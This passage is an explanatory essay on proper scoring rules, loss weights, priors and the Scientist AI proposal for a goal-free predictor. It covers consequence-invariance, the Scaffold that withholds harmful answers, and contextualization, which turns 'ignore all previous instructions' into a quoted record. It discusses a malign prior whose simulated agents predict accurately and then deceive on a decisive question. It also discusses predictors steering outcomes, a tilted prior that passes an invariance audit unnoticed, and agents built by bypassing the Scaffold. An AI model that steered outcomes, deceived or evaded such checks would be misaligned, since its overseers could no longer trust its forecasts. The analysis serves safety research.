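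An engineer who knows the weight can undo its effect. Solving the formula for p gives p = q/(2 − q), which turns 0.46 back into 0.3. Caplin and colleagues tried this on a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images and trained with equal weights, with 9 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, and with 99 to 1. Before the correction, only the equal weights produced scores that matched how often the patients had pneumonia. After it, the scores from all three matched closely.

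The correction recovers the right probability only if training has worked well enough that the engineer could not lower the loss by replacing every 0.46 with some other number. She can check this against the outcomes. If it rained on 30 per cent of the days when the classifier's output was 0.46, the output is what the doubled weight should produce. The neighbour could not make this check from the umbrella seller's bets.

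### Forecasters with a stake in the event

Proper scoring rules were meant for people, and people have lives outside the forecasting contest. Suppose we ask the umbrella seller for her probability of rain and charge her a few pence according to the squared loss. She is nearly sure of rain, at 0.9, but a penny is worth nine times as much to her on a dry day. In utility, the penalty she expects is proportional to

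0.9 × 1 × (1 − q)² + 0.1 × 9 × q² = 0.9(1 − q)² + 0.9q²,

so her best report is 0.5. The rule is strictly proper, and it has recovered the same wrong number as Savage's bets.

Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed this problem in 1988, in work that appears again in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. They compared scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability, lotteries and promissory notes. If each extra pound is worth the same to the expert however rich she is, all three methods give her true probability. Her income from umbrellas then adds an amount that depends on the weather but not on her report, so it cannot affect what she reports. If extra pounds matter less as she gets richer, lotteries still work as long as she has no other stake in the event. Without such a stake, scoring rules and promissory notes work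 only in the limit, as the payments shrink to nothing.

Kadane and Winkler (1987) show in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that small payments are enough only if the expert's fortune is also independent of the event. De Finetti had hoped that small payments alone would be enough in practice. Paying the umbrella seller in tenths of a penny would leave her report at 0.5, because the ratio between the value of money on dry and wet days would not change. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, combined theory with an experiment and found complex distortions when people had a financial stake in what they were predicting, or could hedge their prediction by taking another action.

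Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, offers a partial remedy that requires a way to make the event more likely. Suppose we have a machine that can make rain a little more likely, and we let the umbrella seller choose between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings her £10 and turns on the machine, and tails does neither. In the other, heads brings her £10 and tails turns on the machine. Since £10 is worth more to her on a dry day, she picks the second toss, which never combines the money with the machine. By Tsakas's theorem, her choice shows that her report was too low, but not by how much.

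An engineer doesn't need this test for her own classifier. The network has no finances of its own, and the loss weights that correspond to the seller's need for money are in the training code. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a further problem: experts who care about what people will do with a forecast may misreport to influence the decision. This requires reports that affect outcomes.

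### One answer for two questions

Every real predictor has limited capacity, and sometimes has to treat different cases alike. Suppose that a very small model must give the same answer to two questions, one with a true probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. If a share w of the training examples concerns the first question, both log loss and squared loss are lowest at the weighted average,

q = 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w).

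With equal shares, the model answers 0.5 to both questions. With 90 per cent on the first question and 10 per cent on the second, it answers 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 to both.

A larger model that could answer the questions separately would give 0.2 and 0.8 under either weighting. The weight on a question multiplies the loss for "yes" and "no" equally, so it does not change which probability minimises the expected loss. Weights on questions therefore leave an exact posterior unchanged, whereas a weight on one class distorts even a perfect predictor's output. Weights on questions also do not favour a particular answer. If we swapped the two true probabilities and kept the 90/10 weights, the smaller model's output would be 0.74 instead of 0.26.

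The damage is harder to repair, though, because an engineer who knows the weights still cannot work back from 0.26 to 0.2 and 0.8. True probabilities of 0.24 and 0.44 would have produced the same output. The model may even look accurate, since the event happens 26 per cent of the time over all the training examples for which it gives 0.26. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a paper on language models, proves a general version of this: a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to a set of possible adjustments exactly when none of them would lower its loss. The small model is calibrated with respect to moving both answers up or down together. It is not calibrated with respect to moving them apart, which would lower its loss but which it cannot do.

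When capacity is limited, the choice between proper losses can matter as well. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they think one has to choose a rule that suits the application. Squared and log loss ranked the two weekend forecasters differently in this way. An engineer who must choose between two flawed models is therefore deciding which errors matter more, even if a perfect model would report the true probabilities under either loss.

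Class weights do extra harm to a limited learner. Autor and colleagues separate two things that a loss rewards: choosing a good output for a given probability and learning to tell cases apart. With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 0.977 for a patient whose probability of pneumonia is 0.3 and 0.993 for one whose probability is 0.6. These outputs are so close that training does little to teach the network to tell the two patients apart. If the network doesn't learn the difference, correcting its outputs afterwards cannot recover it.

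Autor and colleagues tested this by training one image classifier with the 99 to 1 weights throughout and another with equal weights, then applying the 99 to 1 weights to the second network's outputs. They graded both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the network trained on it, but the network trained with equal weights did better on average in every application. Its loss was 7 per cent lower for pneumonia and 27 per cent lower for recognising cats in small photographs, but only 1.4 per cent lower for infiltration, another lung condition. The experiments cover two collections of images and mostly one extreme ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that weighted training might do better where the early learning is very easy. Still, the results give a practical reason to learn probabilities first and apply values later.

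Some reinforcement learning researchers instead fit the model to a goal on purpose. They call a model value-equivalent to an environment if each plan in a chosen set has the same expected value in both. DeepMind's MuZero, a game-playing system from 2019, learned a model that had to predict rewards, the value of positions and promising moves, but did not have to reproduce the board. This saves capacity because the model can leave out details that don't affect the goal.

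A model built to serve one person's goal may ignore differences that matter to someone else. Suppose a walker dislikes drizzle and downpours equally, and the true probability is 0.3 for drizzle and 0.1 for a downpour. A model that swapped these probabilities would still give a 0.4 chance of getting wet and would value every walk correctly. But it would give a farmer worried about flooding three times the true probability of a downpour. Such a model can have definite probabilities and no goal of its own, yet the walker's goal has determined where it is wrong.

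The formal account of Scientist AI deals with limited capacity through idealised assumptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the exact posterior on every permitted question, so question weights would not affect a predictor that reached it. For a predictor still in training, they assume that its answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people will actually ask, measured by how often each comes up, so a rare question could still get a bad answer even if a great deal depended on it.

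### A prior tilted towards good news

A predictor that matches the posterior exactly can still reflect somebody's wishes if the prior does. Suppose a gloomy hypothesis and a cheerful one deserve equal probabilities before the data. A designer who likes the cheerful one multiplies its odds by three, which changes the odds of gloomy to cheerful from 1:1 to 1:3. In Jeffrey's theory, different pairs of probability and desirability functions can fit the same preferences, and the designer's tilt has the same form as the change in probabilities from one such pair to another. If the gloomy hypothesis has desirability −1 and the cheerful one 1, setting c to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.75.

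Now suppose each new observation is twice as likely if the gloomy hypothesis is true. Each one doubles its odds.

| Observations | Gloomy hypothesis, fair prior | Gloomy hypothesis, tilted prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

After two observations, the odds become 4:3, so the gloomy hypothesis is now more probable despite the tilt against it. The factor of three remains in the odds but matters less as evidence accumulates. If no observation distinguishes the hypotheses, the odds stay at 1:3.

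This can happen with important questions, such as whether a new drug damages the liver after thirty years, when no patient has taken it for more than ten. If the hypotheses that it does and that it never does give the same probabilities to everything doctors have seen so far, the existing records can't show which is right, and more ten-year records wouldn't help. Bengio and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so that what doctors know about similar drugs is evidence about this one. But if the evidence doesn't show how similar the drugs are, the prior still determines how similar the predictor takes them to be.

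With either prior, the posterior is goal-free in the sense that it has a definite value whatever utilities we pair with it. This holds even if the designer tilted the prior out of wishful thinking, so Bengio and colleagues also require the prior to be neutral. Their safety argument does not cover priors engineered to steer outcomes.

### Simplicity as a neutral choice

Their example of a neutral prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions. In the usual version, we write each hypothesis as a computer program and give it a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior of this kind, which covers every hypothesis that can be written as a program.

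If the true hypothesis has a 100-bit program, the total log loss of a predictor that uses the universal prior is at most about 100 bits higher than that of a predictor who knew the truth from the start, however much data arrives. The method uses no utilities, and nobody has to list the hypotheses in advance.

But the lengths depend on the programming language. A pair of hypotheses might take 20 and 22 bits in one language and 23 and 21 in another, which changes the odds from 4:1 to 1:4. With a translator program, any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other, so a hypothesis's length never differs between languages by more than the length of a translator. This limit is loose, because a 50-bit translator allows the weight of a hypothesis to change by a factor of about a quadrillion. Fifty observations that each favoured the right hypothesis by 2:1 would make up for such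 a factor, but there are no such observations on the question about the drug.

A simplicity prior is therefore not the only reasonable choice, but it can still be neutral in the sense that nobody chose it for the answers it gives. An engineer who picks a standard language before looking at any forecasts makes an arbitrary choice, but she does not put her wishes into the prior. If she instead tries ten languages and keeps the one with the most reassuring forecasts, she does put them in. The formula looks the same in both cases, and an outsider who saw only the resulting odds could not tell which she had done.

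### Hypotheses that contain agents

The universal prior has a stranger problem, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. Since the prior covers every program, it includes programs that simulate whole universes. Such a program can be short if its universe has simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in that universe. They might realise that people elsewhere make predictions by weighting programs by length. They could then make some easily located part of their universe produce accurate predictions of our data until a question came up that mattered to them, and answer that one in whatever way served their purposes.

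Ordinary evidence would not expose them in time. Until the decisive question, their program would predict as well as the true hypothesis, so the odds would depend on length alone. If the true hypothesis were 300 bits long and theirs 310, theirs would have about a thousandth of the weight. If theirs were 290 bits long, it would have nearly all of it. The guarantee about total loss would not help either. Giving a probability of 0.01 to something that then happens adds less than 7 bits to the loss, so a predictor could make a disastrous error on one question and remain well within a limit of 100 bits.

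There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen in practice. Besides the laws of its universe, the program has to specify where in that universe to read the predictions, which may take many bits. The beings would have to work out which predictions people rely on, and have some reason to care. A prior that also penalised programs for running time would give very little weight to a simulation of an entire civilisation, and no real network could run one. But a smaller version of the problem can arise without a simulated universe. A predictor might model part of its data as the output of a hidden agent, and then predict what such an agent would want to happen next.

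Bengio and colleagues briefly consider a posterior that explains the data through "a hidden strategic actor". They reply that causing serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which few predictors with a given training loss would have. This reply applies to predictors that depart from the posterior. If the posterior itself gave the hidden actor a large probability, a predictor could match it exactly and the reply would not apply. For that case they rely on a separate condition, that the exact posterior is safe once the system withholds answers it judges too dangerous.

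They also expect that, under a broad prior, mechanisms that could support a complicated harmful plan would occupy only a small part of the space of models. For a simplicity prior to give these mechanisms little weight, they would have to be long as well as rare, because a single 20-bit hypothesis has as much weight as 1,024 hypotheses of 30 bits.

Even in the worst case, the predictor would have no preference about what happens. A fixed rule would have led it to a false belief. But its answers would follow the aims of the imagined agents, and its own lack of goals would not help people who acted on those answers.

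### Rudner, Jeffrey and the value-free scientist

Philosophers of science argued about a human version of the disinterested predictor in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

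If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it is better when its probability is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.8 for the belt buckles, with k = 4, and 0.999 for the drug, with k = 999.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956), who later developed the theory of desirability, accepts that the conclusion follows but rejects the premise. A given probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which of them will get the vaccine. A scientific law may bear on many decisions, and the consequences of error differ in each, so there is no single threshold for the scientist to apply. Jeffrey suggests that scientists should assign probabilities and leave the acting to others, though he doesn't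 present this as fully satisfactory.

Rudner had anticipated this suggestion. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgment. That doesn't seem to follow, because a forecaster can have a credence of 0.4 in rain without accepting any statement about her credence, and a network can compute 0.4 without applying a threshold to anything. But Rudner is still partly right, because someone has to decide when the calculation is accurate enough to publish. An engineer might train a rain forecaster for a day but a drug-safety model for a month, because the second model's errors could do more harm.

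Jeffrey's proposal works well for class weights. An engineer can train with equal weights, or correct for weights she knows, and let the doctor and the monkey's owner apply their own thresholds to the same probability. The experiments by Autor and colleagues suggest that either approach often improves the probabilities.

Limited capacity is a more awkward problem for him. Rudner mentions an old argument that scientists make value judgments when they choose which problems to study, and the standard reply that this choice comes before the science and isn't part of it. He finds neither satisfactory. The standard reply fails for a limited model because the choice of problems affects the answers. The small model's answer to the same question is 0.5 or 0.26, depending on how much its designer cared about a different question. Even if she reports the number honestly and leaves every decision to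 the user, her interests will have shaped it.

Jeffrey acknowledges a difficulty with priors. Inferring a hypothesis from a sample generally requires them, but many statisticians of his time thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning any. Choosing a prior need not involve a moral judgment of Rudner's kind, because a scientist can prefer simple hypotheses without asking how bad a mistake would be. But the probability she reports may depend more on her assumptions than on her evidence, and readers can't tell from the number alone how much it depends on each.

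She could report a range instead. If priors between 0.25 and 0.75 all seem reasonable for the gloomy hypothesis, two observations in its favour give a range from 0.57 to 0.92, and ten give a range from 0.997 to nearly 1. For the drug that nobody has taken for thirty years, the range would still be 0.25 to 0.75. A user would at least see that the data had not settled the question, although somebody would have to decide which priors were reasonable.

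## How Scientist AI defines a predictor without goals

The designers of Scientist AI have to choose a dataset, a prior and a training objective, and any of these could give the finished system a preference. Their 2026 papers explain how they hope to avoid this and define success mathematically. The system is still being built. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues reported that they were testing each component at increasing scales.

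### What the training data records

Suppose a shopper asks whether an electric heater is safe, meaning that it won't overheat in normal use. The web contains many copies of the manufacturer's statement that it is. A language model trained to continue text learns that sentences about this heater tend to end in "safe", whether or not the heater is safe. Fornasiere and colleagues give an extreme example in which people flood the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on this data would repeat the claim, and every extra copy would make the error harder to fix.

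Scientist AI's designers therefore want an automated step, which they call contextualization, to rewrite every record before training. A direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem becomes a factual statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset would record only that the company said so. For the heater, some of the records might look like this:

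| Raw material | Record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| "Our heater is safe" | Company X stated on 3 March that its heater is safe | communication act |
| A laboratory thermometer reading of 94°C | The plug reached 94°C in the laboratory's test | factual statement |
| "Best heater ever!" | A customer wrote "Best heater ever!" in a review | communication act |

Whether the heater is safe is now a latent variable, which means that no record states it as a fact and the system has to infer it. Suppose the prior probability that the heater is safe is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The company would call the heater safe with probability 0.99 if it was safe and 0.9 if it wasn't, so its statement only raises the odds to 9.9. A reading of 94°C is six times as likely if the heater is unsafe, which cuts the odds to 1.65 and the probability to 0.62. If a thousand websites copied the company's statement without checking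 it, the probability would still be 0.62, because they would have copied it whether or not the heater was safe.

Contextualization is also meant to make the system safer. People write to persuade, flatter and threaten, and a model that imitates their writing may learn to pursue their aims. A system trained on records of who said what is less likely to imitate them. For example, the instruction "ignore all previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words.

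This assumes that "the heater is safe" means the same thing inside the system as it does to the shopper. The system could instead take the sentence to mean "companies call the heater safe", an interpretation that would predict advertisements very well. Bengio and colleagues reply that the intended meaning also helps explain laboratory tests, fires, recalls and complaints in other languages, so a system that has to account for all of them should settle on it. They treat this as an assumption that engineers should test. It seems safer for heaters than for subjects where people can measure very little, and they don't guarantee that the system would find the truth about moral questions.

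### From the question to the answer

The Predictor, the part of the system that answers the shopper's question, is a neural network that takes a statement, along with any conditions, and returns a probability. It keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues would train it from random weights instead of adapting an existing language model, because their argument relies on training with contextualized data only. If two theories fit the records equally well, the Predictor should average over them. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that it would have no drive to run an experiment to find out which is right.

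The Predictor can answer directly, or it can get help from an Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might bear on the question. For the heater, the Explainer might propose that the thermostat came from a faulty batch. The Predictor then supplies all the probabilities. If it gives the faulty batch a probability of 0.3, and gives the heater a 0.2 chance of being safe with a faulty thermostat and 0.8 with a sound one, the answer is

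0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62.

This matches the direct answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that the law of total probability requires the two routes to agree, and that a predictor which violates it gives answers that depend on how the question is broken down. Scientist AI's training objective penalises such inconsistencies. Current language models receive no such training, and earlier studies found that their probabilities for a statement and its negation may not even add up to 1.

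Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, hold only the Predictor to a high standard of neutrality. The Explainer may propose misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor evaluates them. If the Predictor's probabilities were exact, the Explainer's choice of hypothesis would not matter, since averaging over any other hypothesis would also give 0.62. But a real Predictor might evaluate the faulty-batch hypothesis accurately and another inaccurately, and then the Explainer's choice would affect the answer.

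The answer then goes to the Scaffold, the surrounding code that decides whether to release it. The Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of some harm chosen by the designers, both if the answer is released and if it isn't. Telling the shopper "0.62" probably makes a fire less likely, so the Scaffold releases it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor answers 55 per cent but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

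In the formal version of the rule, the Scaffold compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the chance of harm would have been 1 per cent without an answer, releasing the answer about the toxin adds

ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75.

The Scaffold withholds an answer if this increase reaches a set threshold. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as a rise from 1 to 9 per cent, so the rule can block an answer even when the chance of disaster is small. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A doctor waiting for a diagnosis would be in such a situation.

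The Scaffold takes consequences into account, which its designers accept as long as it follows explicit, auditable rules. The same condition applies when an answer would affect what it describes and several different answers would each prove correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the design leaves the choice among those answers to the Scaffold, not the Predictor.

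### Agency, and what counts as a goal

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as having three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes and to favour behaviour that brings them about. Removing any one pillar should make a system much less dangerous.

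The Predictor can only output numbers, but numbers can affect the world, as a central bank's inflation forecast does when it moves markets. Much of the Predictor's safety therefore depends on its having no goals, and on what a goal is.

Scientist AI defines a goal-directed system as one that breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine playing White fits this definition because it favours a win for White over a win for Black, although it could just as well have had the opposite aim. Gravity has no such preference, since it pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is sitting under the tree. A program that prints 0.4 for every input also has no goal under this definition, because it doesn't favour any event in the world over another, even though we can describe it as wanting to print 0.4.

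LawZero also uses a broader notion, in which a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. The forecaster who allowed for the effect of her own warnings on petrol stations would care in this sense, even if she had no preference between full and empty pumps, but the symmetry definition doesn't count her as having a goal.

The words "a priori" are needed to tell a preference from a belief. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.25 treats rain and dry weather differently, but this may only reflect the evidence. To know whether it reflects a preference, we need to know which outcomes were equivalent to begin with. In the mathematical version, the prior and the past determine this.

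### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues start from the set of all complete ways the world could be, past and future. A relabeling, σ, matches each possible world with exactly one other, or with itself, under two conditions:

- Matched worlds have the same past. The past includes the dataset, everything that might have caused it, and the causal models that describe how the world works.
- The prior gives every event E the same probability as the relabeled event σE.

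Suppose a fair draw next week will decide whether Ashby or Barton gets a new hospital. One relabeling pairs each world in which Ashby wins with the world that differs only in the draw and its effects. Bengio and colleagues represent all future chance by variables that behave like fair coin tosses, so reversing any set of these tosses gives another relabeling of this kind.

They then define consequence-invariance for three kinds of object. Each condition has to hold for every relabeling σ:

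- A predictor Q is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for all questions it can receive. Here y is the statement in question and x is the condition.
- An objective J is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabeled one.
- A training process is invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as probable as a step from Q to Q′.

A predictor that gives Ashby a 0.6 chance of the hospital and Barton 0.4 is not invariant. An invariant objective must penalise it as much as a predictor that gives Barton 0.6 and Ashby 0.4. Doubling the weight on Ashby's wins, as with the classifier that counted rain double, would break this invariance. An invariant training process must be as likely to correct Ashby's 0.6 to 0.55 in the first predictor as to correct Barton's 0.6 to 0.55 in the second.

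Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but they don't require this of a predictor in mid-training. They also argue that an objective cannot be invariant if it rewards predictors for good consequences. Suppose predictors Q₁ and Q₂ are equally accurate, but the objective J gives Q₁ the lower loss because its answers bring the hospital to Ashby, while those of Q₂ bring it to Barton. If we swap the towns, σQ₁ brings the hospital to Barton and σQ₂ brings it to Ashby. J still favours Ashby, so J(σQ₁) is higher than J(σQ₂). But invariance requires J(σQ₁) = J(Q₁) and J(σQ₂) = J(Q₂), so the loss of Q₁ would have to be both lower and higher than that of Q₂.

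This argument is informal, and Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the symmetry condition and a plain ban on rewarding consequences to future work. They also admit that the symmetry would be hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour. They expect engineers to build an objective that has the symmetry by construction.

### Why the exact posterior passes

The proof that the exact posterior is invariant is short. Write D for the dataset. By the definition of conditional probability,

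Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

D belongs to the past, which σ leaves alone, so D and σD are the same event. We can therefore treat each combination as one relabeled event:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σ(y and x and D)) / P₀(σ(x and D)).

The prior gives a relabeled event the same probability as the original, so we can drop σ from the top and the bottom:

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = Pₙ(y | x).

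The proof does not involve utility. In the hospital example, the posterior must give each town a probability of 0.5, regardless of who would benefit. The proof also works for any prior, because the only fact it uses about P₀ is that σ preserves it, which is true by definition.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what invariance excludes with a marker on a line of whole numbers. The marker starts at 0 and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each move, the Predictor gives a probability that the marker will move right. If that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. The marker could be a share price that traders push whichever way the forecast points. Any probability in this range becomes accurate once the Predictor gives it, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever making a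 mistake.

One relabeling swaps left and right throughout, including in the Predictor's own answers. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right at z) = Q(left at −z) = 1 − Q(right at −z).

If b(z) is the probability of moving right minus 1/2, this means b(−z) = −b(z), so b(0) = 0. The table gives the probability of moving right for two predictors, one that steers towards 3 and one that steers towards 0.

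| Position | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Steering towards 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Steering towards 3 violates the condition. The probabilities at 1 and −1 should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. The probability at 0 should be 0.5, but it isn't, because the predictor pushes right there. Steering towards any other nonzero target g from both sides also violates the condition, because the predictor must push right at 0 if g is positive and left if g is negative.

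A predictor that steers the marker towards 0 passes the invariance test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The effect on the marker can be large. With the probabilities in the table, the marker would in the long run spend about 87 per cent of its time within two places of 0. If the predictor always answered 0.5, the marker would be about eight places from 0, on average, after 100 steps. So a predictor that kept a share price close to today's level could be invariant.

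A predictor can also push the marker away from the centre. If it steers towards 3 whenever the marker is on the right and towards −3 whenever it is on the left, it meets the invariance condition, and which target the marker reaches depends only on chance. An invariant predictor cannot favour one of two mirror-image outcomes, but it can make both more likely than the outcomes in between. That would be a problem if the two outcomes were a boom and a crash and both were harmful.

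More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, Bengio and colleagues put the marker on a ring and choose its starting position at random after the Predictor is deployed. Every position is then equivalent, so an invariant predictor has to give the same answer everywhere and cannot steer towards any particular place. If left and right are also interchangeable, the only possible answer is 0.5.

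The real world has fewer symmetries than a ring. If the past determines a future event, no relabeling can change it, and the condition does not apply to it. A relabeling also helps only if people can ask the Predictor about both the original event and its counterpart. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and do not analyse how many such pairs there are.

### What happens if the prior contains a wish

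The verdict on steering towards 3 depends on a prior that gives equal probability to every set of answers the system might release. Suppose the prior instead gave probability 1 to the set of answers that steers towards 3. The mirror relabeling would change that probability to 0, so it would no longer preserve the prior and would not be part of the test. The steering predictor would then match the exact posterior and pass. Bengio and colleagues use a case like this to conclude that every invariance the posterior satisfies depends on the prior.

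This brings back the problem of separating beliefs from desires. In Jeffrey's theory, multiplying each probability by 1 + c·des mixes desirability into the probabilities, and a designer could give a predictor a prior of that form. Bengio and colleagues don't work out whether it would pass the test, so the answer given here is an inference from their definitions.

If the gloomy and cheerful hypotheses are two causal models, and a future coin toss brings good luck on heads, the designer can tilt the prior in two ways. She can multiply the probability of each combination of model and toss outcome by 1 + 0.5·des, or she can tilt only the probabilities of the models and leave the coin fair.

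| | Desirability | Fair prior | Everything tilted | Only the models tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy, tails | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Gloomy, heads | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| Cheerful, tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.375 |
| Cheerful, heads | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |

If she tilts everything, the probability of heads rises to 0.625. This breaks the rule that future chance events behave like fair coin tosses, so the framework excludes such a prior.

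If she tilts only the prior over causal models, the coin stays fair, so swapping heads and tails preserves the tilted prior just as it preserved the fair one. No permitted relabeling can match a gloomy world with a cheerful one, because the causal models count as part of the past. The two priors therefore have exactly the same relabelings, and the posterior from the tilted prior passes the consequence-invariance test, even if an auditor takes the relabelings from the fair prior. The same holds for any tilt that depends only on the past and never reduces a probability to zero. Consequence-invariance can therefore detect wishful thinking about chance events, but not about how the world works.

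This tilt is more harmful in a predictor than in Jeffrey's theory, where adjusted utilities compensate for the tilted probabilities and the agent's preferences stay the same. A predictor has no utilities to adjust, so its users combine the tilted probabilities with their own utilities and may make worse decisions.

The Scaffold is one such user. Suppose the probability of harm if it releases an answer is 0.3 under the gloomy model and 0.01 under the cheerful one, and the probability if it withholds the answer is 0.01 under both. With the fair prior, the probability of harm after release is 0.155, and the log-odds of harm are 2.90 higher than if the answer is withheld. With the tilted prior, the probability is 0.0825 and the log-odds are 2.19 higher. A Scaffold that withholds answers when this increase exceeds 2.5 would withhold the answer under the fair prior and release it under the tilted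 one.

Several other requirements in the 2026 paper might exclude the tilted prior:

- Every causal model must have a positive prior probability. The tilt allows this.
- The data must become more and more informative about the causal models. This wears the tilt away where observations can tell the models apart, but not elsewhere.
- Training must not reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The tilt favours pleasant hypotheses, whatever the answers lead to, and training takes the resulting posterior as its target.
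- The exact posterior, together with the Scaffold's rule, must add little risk of harm over a whole series of answers. But the definition measures this risk with the same posterior, so a danger that the tilt conceals would not show up here either.
- The prior must be neutral, for example by favouring short descriptions. A formula based only on length has no place for desirability, so this does exclude the tilt.

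Only the last requirement rules out goals, and it concerns how the designers made the prior. An auditor could check it if the prior were an explicit formula. In a neural network, part of the prior lies in the architecture and the starting weights, where a preference for pleasant hypotheses would be much harder to find.

### Classifying chess moves and playing chess

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine has a goal and that a classifier trained on the likelihood of its data does not. Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that the same network could be both. For example, an engineer could train a network to grade chess moves and use it as a classifier by printing its grades in a book of famous games. Adding a few lines of code that play the highest-graded move would make it a chess engine and change what people call its outputs, but the network itself would stay the same.

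The designers can reply that agency belongs to the whole system, and that the goal is in the code added to choose a move. Suppose the chess network grades each move by White's probability of winning if both sides play well afterwards. A father playing White who wants to lose to his daughter can use the same network and play the move with the lowest grade, so the network doesn't determine whether the system plays to win or to lose. In Scientist AI, Lu and Bengio place agency in the Scaffold, which receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the fault, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole, and predefined thresholds would determine whether the installation goes ahead.

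This reply cannot hold for every network, since one can also describe a scheming chatbot as merely predicting words. But estimating White's chances is different from trying to make White win. Suppose the network learns that its operator now always plays the move with the lowest grade. If it were trying to win for White, it would reverse its grades so that the operator played the best move. A network that only estimates White's chances would leave its grades unchanged, because they estimate those chances given good play after the move, whatever the operator actually does. The difference is whether a network chooses its outputs for what people will do with them, regardless of how anyone describes it.

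The critics are right, though, that a predictor can select nothing for its effects and still provide most of what a dangerous agent needs. To forecast how a skilled fraudster will behave, it has to model how fraud works, and a short program could query it for the fraudster's next move and then carry out that move. Lu and Bengio accept that the boundary of a system is relative, and that a model and its surrounding controls may together form a larger system that needs its own check. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

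Fornasiere and colleagues think two restrictions on users may be enough for the public version. People could ask only about facts, and could not ask how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out harmful questions. These restrictions work only while someone trustworthy controls access, because anyone who obtained the Predictor without its Scaffold could write the short program.

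### Which sense of "goal-free" the definition secures

Consequence-invariance makes a finished Predictor goal-free in the sense that concerns training, meaning that it was not selected for the effects of its answers. Engineers can check much of this directly by reading the training objective, the weights given to different questions and the rule for choosing between saved versions.

The proof that answers do not favour some effects over others covers only the exact posterior, and only futures that the prior treats alike. How far a real Predictor shares this property depends on how close training brings it to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that it gets close on nearly all the questions people will ask. Until then, their safety bound also relies on the assumption that training does not happen to concentrate on dangerous predictors.

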